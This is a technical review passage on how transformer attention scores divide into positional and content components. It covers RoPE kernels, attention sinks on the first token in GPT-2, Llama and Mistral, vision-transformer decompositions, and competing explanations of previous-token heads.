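The head and the query are the same in both rows. Five of the 14 sampled offsets fall among the nearest 16 tokens, whereas only 16 of the full 10,000 do. *TriAttention* spaces its offsets this way on purpose, so that the thousands of distant tokens don't outweigh the few nearby ones. This is reasonable for testing whether the predicted curve has the right shape, but the result can't be read as a share of all score variance. In this example the nearest 16 tokens get about 3% of the attention, which is a small share even though it is twenty times what an even spread would give them.

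Sampling at powers of two also leaves out the sink almost entirely. The sample pairs a query with the first token only if the distance between them is a power of two, which is true of about 14 queries in a sequence of 10,000. If the test included the first token for every query, the correlation could fall sharply in heads with a strong sink, because the first token sits at a different offset for each query and a single curve over offsets can't peak at every one of those offsets.

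The correlation may also overstate the kernel's effect. In real text the content term may vary with distance too, and a correlation can't separate the effects of the two. The paper nevertheless takes it as confirmation that concentrated queries and keys cause attention to favour certain distances.

The memory-saving method gives more practical evidence. To select which tokens to keep, it combines the average query with each token's real key at a range of future offsets. In the four-way split, this is the kernel plus the key-only term. The method adds a second score based on the lengths of the keys. Neither score depends on the current query's content.

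*TriAttention* tested this on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, with eight attempts at each and solutions up to 32,768 tokens long. Qwen3-8B got 40.8% right with all its keys, 43.3% when it kept only 4,096 tokens, and 32.9% when it kept 2,048. The gain at 4,096 is six attempts out of 240, so it is probably noise. Without the distance-based part of the calculation, accuracy at 2,048 tokens fell to 21.2%. A calculation that ignores the query's content is evidently good at finding a few thousand tokens worth keeping.

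Choosing tokens is much easier than predicting their scores, though. Once the method has chosen the tokens, the model computes their scores in full, including the content term. In a test where the model had to simulate a graph search and backtrack to earlier steps, the method matched full memory at low to moderate depths but began to lag beyond a depth of 18.

### Heads that attend at a fixed offset

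Some heads depend on position far more than the average head does. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in which each token attends to the token a fixed number of places back. This forms a diagonal stripe when the attention weights are drawn as a grid of queries against keys. They called a head slash-dominant at an offset if tokens gave it at least 10% of their attention on average, over 500 long documents cut to 6,000 tokens. Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct all had such heads at offsets between 0 and 4.

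Ten percent is much more than the roughly 0.15% an even spread would give. But up to 90% of the attention can still go to other tokens, so the label doesn't mean that position explains everything the head does.

The stripes don't depend on meaningful text. In the most convincing test, which replaced the documents with random tokens, the average weight on the stripe was generally as high as before or higher, and most heads kept at least half of their original weight on it. Random tokens should have disrupted any head that attended to the previous token because of, say, a grammatical relation.

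Cheng and colleagues then tested whether the queries and keys in these heads were nearly constant. They stacked a head's queries into a matrix and computed the largest fraction of the total squared length that lay along a single direction, then did the same for the keys. This fraction would be 1 if every query were a multiple of one vector (a rank-one matrix). Averaged over the slash-dominant heads, it exceeded 0.9 in every model for the queries or the keys, but not always for both. It was lower in the other heads. The lengths of the vectors also varied little, with a relative variation of at most 0.12.

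They conclude that RoPE accounts for almost all the differences between scores in these heads. This follows if the queries and keys are both nearly constant. If only the queries are, the third and fourth terms of the split almost vanish, but the key-only term remains, so the head can still score some tokens higher than others at the same distance. If only the keys are, the effect of distance on the score can still depend on the query. The random-token test provides some of the missing evidence by showing that the stripes persist whatever the tokens are.

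Cheng and colleagues found two sources of the nearly constant vectors in the first layer. Qwen2.5 adds a large fixed bias vector to every query and key. Because it does this before the rotation, the bias doesn't cancel in the softmax and becomes a source of distance preferences. Gemma and Llama have no such bias, but their token vectors share a common component that the head's weight matrices amplify.

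To test which of RoPE's rotating pairs matter for the stripes, Cheng and colleagues sorted the 64 pairs into fast, medium and slow groups. They stopped the rotation of six pairs in one group at a time and recomputed the attention. Stopping fast pairs weakened the stripes in all three models, stopping medium pairs weakened them mildly, and stopping slow pairs had the least effect. This makes sense for stripes at short offsets, because only fast pairs rotate much from one token to the next. The experiment compares the groups, but it stopped only about a tenth of all pairs at a time, so it doesn't show what would remain of the stripes if a whole group stopped rotating.

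They also proved that training can produce slash-dominant heads in a simplified two-layer model. The proof assumes that all token vectors share a component and that the cosines of the faster pairs add up to nearly the same value at every offset except one.

These results cover only heads selected for having a stripe, so they can't show how positional a typical head is. With a lower threshold, Cheng and colleagues also found stripes at offsets beyond 1,000, but these received only about a thousandth of the attention, so a head can have a clear positional pattern that accounts for very little of its attention.

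### The kernels of GPT-2

In GPT-2, we can compute kernels for every head, not just the striped ones. Gibson found three types of kernel in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2. Local kernels concentrate on the last few tokens, slowly decaying kernels spread over a wider window, and uniform kernels weight the whole text about equally. *Positional kernels of attention heads*, an online post on the same decomposition, classifies three of the twelve heads as local, seven as slowly decaying and two as close to uniform. The kernels move with the querying token through the text.

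Attention favors nearby tokens in RoBERTa as well as in GPT-2. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that RoBERTa, which reads text in both directions, learns wave-shaped position vectors that help give close tokens high scores.

A kernel's shape doesn't measure how much it explains. Earlier researchers identified head 5 as a duplicate-token head, which attends to previous copies of the current token. Its kernel is nearly uniform, so position is almost no help in predicting which tokens it will attend to. Head 1 also attends to duplicates, but its kernel decays with distance, so it attends more to nearby copies. We would need both the kernel and the content to predict its scores.

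At the other extreme, six slowly decaying heads depend only weakly on content. Gibson approximated their combined effect on the next part of the network with a weighted average over the surrounding tokens, and tested this on 1,000 texts for a set of neurons that respond to context. The median correlation with the true effect was 0.95, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. This close fit doesn't come from position alone. The average also needs a factor for each token's identity, because some of these heads favour or avoid common words like "the".

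In later layers there is no simple sum of token and position to start from. The post therefore averages the keys at each position over about 500 texts and combines these averages with a real query. It then summarises each kernel by its effective token count:

$$\text{ETC} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \text{pos}_i^2}$$

Here $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight that the kernel gives to position $i$. A kernel spread evenly over $m$ tokens has a count of $m$. A kernel that puts half its weight on the previous token and a sixth on each of three other tokens has a count of 3.

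The counts vary widely by layer. In the smallest GPT-2, local kernels are common in the third and fourth layers, while the second layer has more broad kernels, many of them in heads that act purely as fixed kernels. Three known induction heads have nearly uniform kernels. According to the post, the second-layer pattern also appears in GPT-2 Medium and, to some extent, in the largest GPT-2.

These counts exclude the first few tokens of each text because later heads often attend to the opening marker regardless of distance. Cheng and colleagues also excluded the first four positions. Because of these exclusions and the sampled offsets in *TriAttention*, none of the three measurements includes the sink to any significant extent.

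It isn't clear that a sink should count as predictable from position. When *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) moved the BOS token to position 8 in a Llama model and a Mistral model, the sink moved there too. Qwen-2.5-3B doesn't add a BOS token automatically, and its sink appears at the first position. A rule that always predicts a high score at the first position would be right for Qwen but wrong for the altered texts in the other two models.

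RoPE raises a deeper problem for predicting scores from position alone because, as Gibson points out, a head could score one word above another at even positions and below it at odd ones. A preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use RoPE, did not rule out this kind of behaviour, and the paper excludes RoPE models. The post, however, reports that kernels in RoPE models often depend only weakly on the key. If so, a single kernel per head is a decent summary. But in a head where position and content interact strongly, the content term would be large and would also depend heavily on distance.

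The balance between position and content also depends on what a model has to learn. Urrutia and Sanchez Macias (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained a GPT-J model, which uses RoPE, on two reasoning tasks with the same structure. The number task required reasoning about positions, and the letter task required matching symbols. Successful learning coincided with the appearance of pure heads, which behaved either positionally or symbolically. The number task needed both types, and the letter task needed only symbolic heads. Their metric classifies a head's behaviour for a given prompt, which is sensible because a head that looks positional on one kind of text might not on another.

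### A partition for images

The closest thing to the missing partition comes from image recognition. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) builds on the analysis of variance that Song and Zhong developed for language models, and applies the idea to two models with twelve layers of twelve heads each. The first is a standard vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled images, and the second is DINOv2, which was trained without labels. Both cut an image into a grid of patches and treat each patch as a token.

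The method uses 5,000 images to split each patch's vector into an overall average, a part for its position in the grid and a remainder, which it treats as content. Each of the three parts on the query side can interact with each of the three on the key side, which gives nine combinations. Merging combinations that differ only in order, such as position–content and content–position, leaves six. The method also splits the QK matrix into modes, each pairing one query direction with one key direction, and computes the energy, or squared size, of each interaction in each mode.

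Content–content interactions had the most energy in both models, followed by content–position interactions. Together, these two types dominated, especially in the deeper layers. DINOv2 had more content–position energy than the ViT at every layer. Most modes consisted almost entirely of one type of interaction, and heads specialised similarly.

The paper concludes that attention in these models works mainly through content. This conclusion depends partly on counting the mixed type, content–position, as content-based. A content–position score depends on what one patch shows and where the other one is, so it could just as well be counted as positional. Content–content would still be the largest single type.

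Energy also isn't the same as a share of the variance that affects attention. These models don't use RoPE, so the product of a query's content and the average key cancels in the softmax, while the key-only term doesn't. The method averages these two terms as one type and leaves out the covariances between types.

One of the paper's checks that the split cleanly removes position is weaker than it looks. A linear classifier trained to guess a patch's place in the grid did well on the full vectors in early layers, but no better than chance on the content part. This type of classifier relies on differences between the average vectors at each place, and the split makes those averages equal by subtracting them. With equally many examples from every place, the best the classifier can do on the data used for the split is to ignore its input. Position could still affect the content part in other ways,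 such as by making it more variable near the edges of an image.

Even a perfect partition for images wouldn't carry over to text. Every image has the same grid, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a position in the grid gives some information about what is there. But the five-hundredth token of a document could be almost anything. The two image models also differed despite having nearly the same architecture, so training can change the balance between position and content.

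## Why does the first token score so highly?

Researchers have traced the sink most completely in the smallest GPT-2. Ran-Milo and colleagues, who found that 56.3% of its attention goes to the first position, also identified the weights that produce the high score. They then disabled the steps that produce this score one at a time to test whether the sink remained.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 adds a learned constant vector, or bias, to every query and another to every key. With $b_Q$ and $b_K$ for the two biases, the dot product expands to

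$$q_t \cdot k_s = W_Q x_t \cdot W_K x_s \;+\; W_Q x_t \cdot b_K \;+\; b_Q \cdot W_K x_s \;+\; b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The two products that contain $b_K$ are the same for every token the query could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The product $b_Q \cdot W_K x_s$ depends only on the token being scored, so it changes that token's score by the same amount for every query and is part of the key-only term. The rest of the key-only term comes from whatever the vectors $W_Q x_t$ have in common. In layers 4 to 11, $b_Q \cdot W_K x_s$ is far larger at the first position than elsewhere.

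The first token's high score starts with the position vector $p_1$, which GPT-2 adds to the first token of every text. The first layer's MLP, which processes each token separately, turns $p_1$ into a vector in which three of the 768 entries lie more than 15 standard deviations from the average. Such outliers are known as massive activations. Because later layers only add to the residual stream, these entries remain available to them. In most heads, the key matrix $W_K$ gives these entries a lot of weight and maps them to a key that points in the same direction as $b_Q$, so the dot product of the key and $b_Q$ is large and positive.

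Ran-Milo and colleagues define the amplified signal as $\text{MLP}(p_1) + p_1$. This is an approximation because an MLP is not linear, so the effect of position could depend on the token it is added to. They checked the approximation by running the MLP on real tokens with and without the position vector. At the first position, the difference pointed in almost the same direction as the approximation, with a median cosine similarity above 0.99. The similarity fell to 0.76 when they included the first layer's attention and normalisation.

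The table gives the average attention to position 1 after each intervention. The last column roughly converts this average into a score lead, again assuming that the other 29 tokens are tied and ignoring differences between heads.

| Intervention | Attention to position 1 | Implied score lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 3.6 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 2.3 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 | −0.7 |
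| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 | 3.6 |
| After the first MLP, swap the amplified signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| At the same point, swap the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 3.6 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 2.4 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 1.2 |
| Zero the key weights for the three huge entries | 0.367 | 2.8 |
| Zero the key weights for three random entries | 0.563 | 3.6 |

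The first token's high score clearly depends on its position rather than on the word. Erasing the token's embedding, which the paper calls the BOS embedding, changes almost nothing, but giving it the second position's vector leaves it with about half the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Swapping the raw vectors after the first MLP has amplified the signal has almost no effect. Together, the two swaps show that later layers rely on the amplified signal.

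Removing the query bias cuts attention to the first token by more than half, but lowers the token's implied score lead only from 3.6 to 2.3. The remaining 2.3 must come from other sources, which Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge they haven't identified. One candidate is a constant component in $W_Q x_t$, which would act like a second bias. They suggest that models without a query bias may use something like this.

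The first token's lead could also come partly from low scores at other positions. The amplified signals of those positions produce keys that point away from the query bias, so the bias lowers their scores as well as raising the first token's. Ran-Milo and colleagues subtract the smallest value before comparing positions, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each effect.

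This exact circuit can't explain sinks in general. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that other models have sinks without a query bias, without MLPs or without any position encoding. They conclude that training produces a sink using whatever components a model has.

### The BOS token or the first position?

Models with RoPE have no position vector to amplify. In those that use a BOS token, either the token or its position could cause the sink. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* moved BOS to position 8, and the sink followed. The head that attended most to BOS gave it 0.92 of its attention in Llama and 0.94 in Mistral. But in Llama, at least one head still gave 0.59 of its attention to the ordinary token that now came first.

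*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on all heads. It swapped BOS with the 16th token in 100 passages of 64 tokens, and counted the heads that gave a position more than 30% of their attention on average.

| Model | Position 1, normal text | Position 1, after the exchange | Position 16, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
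| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 98% | 17% | 64% |

The sink moves with the BOS token in Mistral. The Llama models end up with two sinks, one at the BOS token and one at the first position.

In Qwen-2.5-3B, whose sink forms without a BOS token, *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* found a head that gave nearly all its attention to whatever token came first. But the same paper reports that replacing BOS with a random uncommon word nearly eliminated the sink in Llama 3.2 1B. Other results seem to conflict with this. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed BOS from the same Llama model and still found a sink at the first position in 79% of heads, compared with 90% before. From the third layer on, removing BOS changed that share by less than one percentage point. Kiya and colleagues also found strong sinks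 in two Llama models without BOS, so most of the evidence suggests that Llama can form a sink on any first token.

In Peng and colleagues' test, removing BOS reduced the share of Mistral's heads with a sink at the first position from 87% to 2%. They think this is because Mistral's attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens. In a long training text, the first token soon drops out of the window, so learning to find it is less useful. The explanation is plausible, but Llama and Mistral differ in other ways too.

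### How a model recognises the first token

*What are you sinking?* (2025) attributes the first token's advantage to RoPE leaving its key unrotated. But RoPE's effect on a score depends only on the offset between query and key, so leaving the first key unrotated can't by itself raise its scores. Kiya and colleagues tested the idea by rotating the first token's key as though it were at a random later position. In five models without BOS, the largest drop in the share of heads with a sink was from 82% to 79%.

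The better-supported explanation is that the first token can attend only to itself. A head's output at any token is a weighted average of value vectors, the vectors that hold what the head copies from each token. At the first token there is just one value vector, so the output equals it. Later tokens average several vectors that point in different directions, and the average tends to be shorter. Peng and colleagues put this into a formula for value vectors of length 1 that share a common component of size $\alpha$. If a token gives weight $p_i$ to each token $i$, the expected squared length of the output is

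$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token, the sum and the squared length are both 1. With $\alpha = 0.6$, a token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a squared length of $0.36 + 0.064 = 0.424$, or a length of about 0.65.

Real models show the same pattern less sharply. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with BOS removed, the average length was 0.87 at the first token, 0.82 at the second and 0.66 at the ninth. The MLPs of the first two layers amplify this small difference. After that, the first token's vector is very large and points in nearly the same direction whatever the word is, which gives later heads a nearly constant direction to match.

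Kiya and colleagues recreated this condition at the 16th token by forcing it to attend only to itself in every layer. The share of heads with a sink at that token rose from almost zero to 84% in Llama 2, 74% in Llama 3.2, 51% in Qwen2 and 47% in Pythia, but only to 15% in Mistral.

In another test, Kiya and colleagues fed models a single token repeated 64 times. Every token could attend to the earlier ones, but all the value vectors were the same, so averaging them had no effect. In Llama 3.2, massive activations appeared at every position, which suggests that the unmixed output matters more than self-attention as such. The evidence was weaker in Mistral and Pythia, where the effect depended on the choice of token.

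### A sink can win with a score near zero

A sink needs a higher score than the other tokens, but the score doesn't have to be large. Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, studied the geometry of queries and keys in Llama 3 8B and checked their findings in Gemma and OLMo. They found that queries form one tight cluster and keys another, as *TriAttention* also found. The two clusters lie roughly on opposite sides of the origin, so the average dot product between a query and a key is negative.

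The first token's key is in neither cluster. It is unusually short, so it lies near the origin. The size of a dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so a short key gets a score close to zero from every query. If ordinary keys score well below zero, the first token scores higher than they do. A token that matches the query can then compete with the first token without a large positive score, as long as its key is close to perpendicular to the query.

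The first token's key is short even though its residual-stream vector is very long. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* reports a length of about 593 in Llama 3.2 3B, some 14 times what is typical later in the text. The rescaling before each head leaves only the vector's direction, which $W_K$ can map to a short key.

The sink's near-zero score is a reasonable inference from the geometry. Wertheimer and colleagues measured the short keys, the negative average products and the sink's first place in the average scores. Their plot divides each score by the largest, so it shows the ranking but not the raw values. *What are you sinking?* agrees that the first key is short but describes it as closely aligned with the queries, which would make the score positive. A short key limits how far above zero the score can be, and it also fits Kiya and colleagues' rotation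 test, since rotating a short vector can't change its dot products much.

This matters for anyone who ranks the terms of a score by size. In a made-up head with 30 tokens, the average query and the average key have a product of −6. We ignore rotation for simplicity.

| Token | Shared term | Content term | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
| Matching token | −6 | 5 | −1 | 26% |
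| Each of 28 others | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |

If we rank terms by absolute size, the −6 comes first, although 29 of the 30 tokens share it. If we look only at positive terms, we see the 5 on the matching token and nothing on BOS, which gets most of the attention. Neither method identifies the sink, because BOS scores highly by lacking the −6 that every other token has.

Adding 6 to every score solves the problem without changing the attention weights. BOS then has a score of 6, the matching token 5 and the rest 0. Splitting off the averages has the same effect. The BOS key is near zero, so its deviation from the average key is roughly $-\bar k$, and the product of that deviation with the average query is +6. The sink therefore appears as a large key-only term. An expansion into features that doesn't subtract an average may not show this term, depending on where it puts the shared part of the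 keys.

A method that removes GPT-2's attention sink may fail on Llama's. In GPT-2, deleting the amplified position signal removes a large contribution to the first token's score. Llama's BOS key is already close to zero, so deleting all its features leaves its score close to zero, which is still the highest score.

The sink's lead also depends on how far below zero the other scores are, and RoPE can change that. Wertheimer and colleagues found that in texts longer than those used in training, the rotation spreads out the two clusters until they overlap. Some ordinary tokens then get high scores by accident, and the sink's share of attention falls towards zero. They argue that this is why models fail on such texts. To test a remedy, they trained small models on texts of 4,096 tokens. A billion-parameter model with ordinary RoPE scored 39.7% on a long-text benchmark at that length and practically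 zero at twice the length. Another version rotated only half of each key's entries, without the slowest speeds, and sharpened the softmax on longer texts. It scored 39.2% at the training length and 35.6% at twice that. The result is consistent with their explanation, but it doesn't prove that losing the sink causes the failure, because the new design changes ordinary scores as well as the sink.

### What a sink does for a head

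Wertheimer and colleagues, like Wynroe and Sharkey, think that a head attends to BOS when it has nothing useful to copy. The head then copies the same value vector in every text, which keeps tokens from mixing more than they should. When a head has a useful token to copy, it shifts weight from BOS to that token.

Sinks seem to hold little information about a text. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* trained classifiers to guess which of four topics a passage covered from the vector at a single position. The classifiers did no better than chance at the positions that received the most attention. But a sink on an ordinary word still encodes that word. In two of Qwen's heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of the head's output.

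Whether the sink helps the model is less certain. On passages of up to 64 tokens, Peng and colleagues found that Mistral's prediction error was slightly lower without BOS (2.39 rather than 2.44), even though its sink at the first position had almost disappeared. So Mistral evidently doesn't need that sink on short texts. However, they measured only the first position, so another token may have become the sink instead.

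A head can also use a sink to represent position. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, studied three early heads in GPT-2 that attend mainly to BOS. The BOS value is the same at every position, so copying it would seem to add no information. But the amount the heads copy depends on where the querying token is. Its position vector predicted the weight on BOS with an $R^2$ of 0.996, 0.935 and 0.911 in the three heads. If that weight is $a(t)$ at position $t$, the head's output is

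$$a(t)\, v_{\text{BOS}} + \text{the contribution of the other tokens}$$

A later layer can estimate $t$ from how much of the fixed vector $v_{\text{BOS}}$ is present. For a given querying word, the weight on this vector alone explained 36%, 23% and 41% of the variation in the heads' outputs.

The attention weight on BOS would depend partly on position even if the scores never changed. Suppose BOS always scores 3.6 above the other tokens, which are tied. It gets 79% of the attention when there are ten others and 27% when there are a hundred. In two of the three heads, the weight on BOS does fall as the text goes on, and competition from more tokens could explain part of this pattern. In the third head the weight rises, so the scores must also change with position.

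GPT-2 uses the resulting signal. Adler and colleagues grouped these three heads with two others that also write position into the residual stream. When they removed only the positional part of the five heads' outputs, GPT-2's prediction error rose by 0.0117, 38 times the effect of their control removals. GPT-2's original position vectors were still there but evidently couldn't fully replace the new signal.

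This positional signal may be counted as content in the four-way split, depending on how we average. If we use one average query for all positions, the change in the BOS score comes from a deviation in the query multiplied by a deviation in the BOS key, which is the content term. If we average separately at each position, the change is part of the kernel instead.

In models with RoPE, the offset from a token to BOS is the token's absolute position, so a head could in principle read position from its score on BOS. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes something similar in a protein model, which learns that proteins usually start with the amino acid methionine. Several heads attended more to BOS when the model had to predict the first amino acid than when it had to predict a later one. In most of these heads, changing only the RoPE rotations reproduced nearly all of the difference. Their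 BOS keys can't be close to zero, because rotating such a key would have little effect.

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measured how much absolute position affects scores in RoPE models more generally. It fitted each head's scores with a separate value for every offset, then added the two tokens' absolute positions as predictors. This explained only another 1.4% to 1.8% of the variance for the average head, and at most 5% for any single head in Llama, 11% in Qwen and 24% in Mistral. A straight-line trend over positions fits a jump at a single token poorly, so these numbers don't measure the sink. The paper attributes most of the effect to the number of competing tokens, which grows through the text. That can explain changes in a head's attention weights, but not in the same head's scores, which are computed before the softmax.

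A sink might also express uncertainty. In a small hand-built transformer from *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a head predicts the next token by attending to earlier places where the same context occurred. BOS acts like a few imaginary observations. If each match has twice the weight of BOS, one match gets two-thirds of the attention and ten matches together get 95%. The weight left on BOS therefore shows how little evidence the head has found.

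### Models with little or no sink

If a sink mainly lets a head do nothing, a model could have another way to do that. Kiya and colleagues name Qwen3-Next and OpenAI's gpt-oss as recent designs that reduce sinks. Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, which multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token. A head can then turn its output down without sending its attention anywhere in particular. In gpt-oss, each head has a learned number $b$ that enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token with nothing to copy:

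$$\text{weight of token } j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^b + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Both designs change what a decomposition of scores has to cover. A gate acts after the softmax, so even a complete account of the scores leaves out how much the gate scales the head's output. In gpt-oss, adding the same constant to all of a query's scores changes the head's output, because $b$ stays fixed. If every real token's score rises by 2, the head copies more. Terms that cancel in other models, such as the product of a query's content with a constant key, now help determine whether the head copies anything. The scores also have a natural reference point in $b$, since a token gets more weight than the extra slot only if its score is above $b$.

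Song and Zhong, Gibson, and Kamath and colleagues decomposed attention scores in GPT-2, Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but did not test either of these designs. Their results therefore don't show how the scores divide when a model has less need of a sink. Content might make up a larger share, but RoPE would still give each head a positional kernel.

Both removing sinks and helping them form earlier can work well. Peng and colleagues trained models with two changes that help the sink form earlier, one of which is to stop training the first position to predict the next token. These models outperformed an ordinary transformer and did about as well as models with gated attention.

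*BOS Summary* (2026) keeps the BOS token but modifies models that take both images and text as input, so that the BOS vector contains a summary of the prompt. At the best layer, the vector was enough to pick out the right prompt from the test set 68% of the time in one Qwen model and 97% in another. Later layers gave less attention to BOS and more to the tokens of the prompt. In such a model, the BOS key can vary with the prompt, so a large key-only term on BOS could contain information about the text.

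## Is attention to the previous token about position or content?

In the sentence "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally", an attention head at "Sally" might attend to "Aunt" because "Aunt" is one token back, or because "Sally" is a first name and "Aunt" is a title. Researchers have used both explanations for previous-token attention, and reached both by dividing attention scores into pairs of parts.

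### Two parts that are nearly always active

The positional explanation comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a model's weights rather than its activations. Their model is small, with 67 million parameters and four layers of six heads, and it uses RoPE. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

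$$W_Q \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Part $c$ computes an activation $a_c$, the dot product of $v_c$ with the residual-stream vector, and adds $a_c u_c$ to the query. Key parts work the same way.

There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum. The method looks for one in which the model needs only a few parts at a time. A second network estimates how much the model needs each part at each token. This estimate, called causal importance, ranges from 0 to 1. Training pushes the estimates down, but it also requires the model's predictions to stay about the same when any parts with low estimates are removed. Training removes these parts in random combinations and in combinations that an adversary picks to disrupt the predictions most.

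In the model's second attention layer, this left 15 query parts and 48 key parts in use. That makes 720 pairs, compared with the 69 million that Wynroe and Sharkey faced in one layer of GPT-2. One part can serve several heads because the method treats the query matrices of all six heads as one large matrix.

Bushnaq and colleagues measure the interaction between two parts in two ways. The data-dependent strength is what the pair adds to a particular score. For a query at position $t$, a key at position $s$ and an offset $\Delta$ between them, it is

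$$a_c(t)\,\left(u_c^\top R_\Delta\, u_{c'}\right) a_{c'}(s)$$

where $u_c$ and $u_{c'}$ now mean the sections that belong to one head. These contributions add up to the head's score, apart from the usual division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$ and a small remainder that the parts don't cover. Because of the rotation $R_\Delta$, the same two activations can raise a score at one offset and lower it at another.

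The static strength does not depend on the text. It replaces each activation with the length of $v_c$ and keeps the sign that the activation usually has on tokens where the part matters. This gives a curve over offsets for each pair in each head. If the curve is flat, distance makes no difference to that pair. Each head has its own softmax, so Bushnaq and colleagues rescale the curves within each head before comparing heads. A pair with a high curve may still have little effect, because the static strength does not account for how active the two parts usually are.

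Query part 316 was causally important on 96.7% of tokens and key part 329 on 99.8%. Their curve is high at short offsets and weak or negative further back. Both parts have their largest weights in the layer's main previous-token head, which puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. However, the curve has a similar shape in other heads.

Removing query part 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query part made no visible difference to average attention. Query part 316 also interacts with other key parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues also tested deleting only its interaction with key part 329 from the scores. This too destroyed the attention to recent tokens.

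One of those other key parts, number 119, was important on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "the" and "and". Its interaction with query part 316 tends to peak further back, at distances that vary by head. One head can keep attending to a full stop or comma many tokens earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest this helps the model keep track of open brackets, quotations and lists.

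In a third pair, both parts are more selective. Query part 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems", and key part 218 responds to "it". Together they make a verb attend to an earlier "it", sometimes an unrelated one in a previous sentence.

These three pairs roughly match three of the terms in the four-way split.

| Query part | Key part | Closest term |
|---|---|---|
| 316, nearly always active | 329, nearly always active | positional kernel |
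| 316, nearly always active | 119, punctuation | key-only term |
| 308, "is" or "seems" | 218, "it" | content term |

Bushnaq and colleagues say that the vast majority of attention scores in this layer seem to involve at least one always-active part. This is an impression rather than a measurement, and it doesn't mean most scores depend only on position. For example, a score from query part 316 and the punctuation part involves an always-active part, but it also depends on which token is a comma.

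Even the first pair may not be purely positional. A part that is important on 99.8% of tokens can still vary in strength. If key part 329 had an activation of 1 on most words and 1.5 on titles, the pair would add 50% more to a title's score than to another word's at the same offset. This extra score would belong to the key-only term, even though the pair looks like a pure position detector in a plot of static strengths.

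The decomposition is imperfect. With all the parts switched on, the model's prediction error is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the parts with a causal importance above zero raises the error to 2.94, which the original model reached after about 12% of its training. The importance estimates are also unreliable, since a persistent adversary can wreck the model's predictions by removing only parts estimated to be unimportant. The evidence for the 316–329 pair is stronger than these flaws suggest, because it also includes a test that removed the pair directly.

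It is less clear that the method would work on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. When they asked a language model which of five text examples did not belong to a given part, it was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62% for parts from their own method. Since this was an MLP matrix, the result doesn't directly concern queries and keys.

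### "First name" meets "title"

Kamath and colleagues give the content explanation in the example where Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats the name "Sally" after a second "Aunt". For the second "Aunt" to attend to "Sally", the "Sally" token must already contain the information that it is an aunt's name. Earlier heads add this information by attending from the first "Sally" to the "Aunt" before it and copying information from "Aunt" to "Sally".

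In all the relevant heads, most of the score seemed to come from the same interaction, between query-side features for first names and key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." Kamath and colleagues label the key-side features "title preceding name", but a token's features can't depend on later tokens, so these can only represent the title itself.

Kamath and colleagues say they ignored positional effects and left them for future work. They expect position to matter because, if a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title. If distance had no effect, "Mr." and "Aunt" would get the same score whenever their title features were equally strong.

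The evidence for this step is also less direct than the evidence for the next one. When Kamath and colleagues scaled the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", the model stopped completing the sentence with "Sally". This shows that later heads use the record on "Sally", but it doesn't show why earlier heads attended to "Aunt" to create it.

### Can both explanations be right?

The two studies looked at different models, so their findings can't directly contradict each other. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for what produces attention to recent tokens over many texts, while Kamath and colleagues explained particular scores in one sentence. Both explanations could even be true of the same score.

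In a made-up example, a head attends from the last word of "Mr. Brown saw Aunt Sally". Its positional kernel adds 4 to the score of the previous token, "Aunt", and the match between a first name and a title adds 3 to the score of each title, "Mr." and "Aunt". We leave out "Sally" itself and any sink.

| Token | Kernel | Name–title match | Score | Attention | Without the match | Without the kernel |
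|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 47.6% |
| Brown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Aunt | 4 | 3 | 7 | 98.0% | 94.8% | 47.6% |

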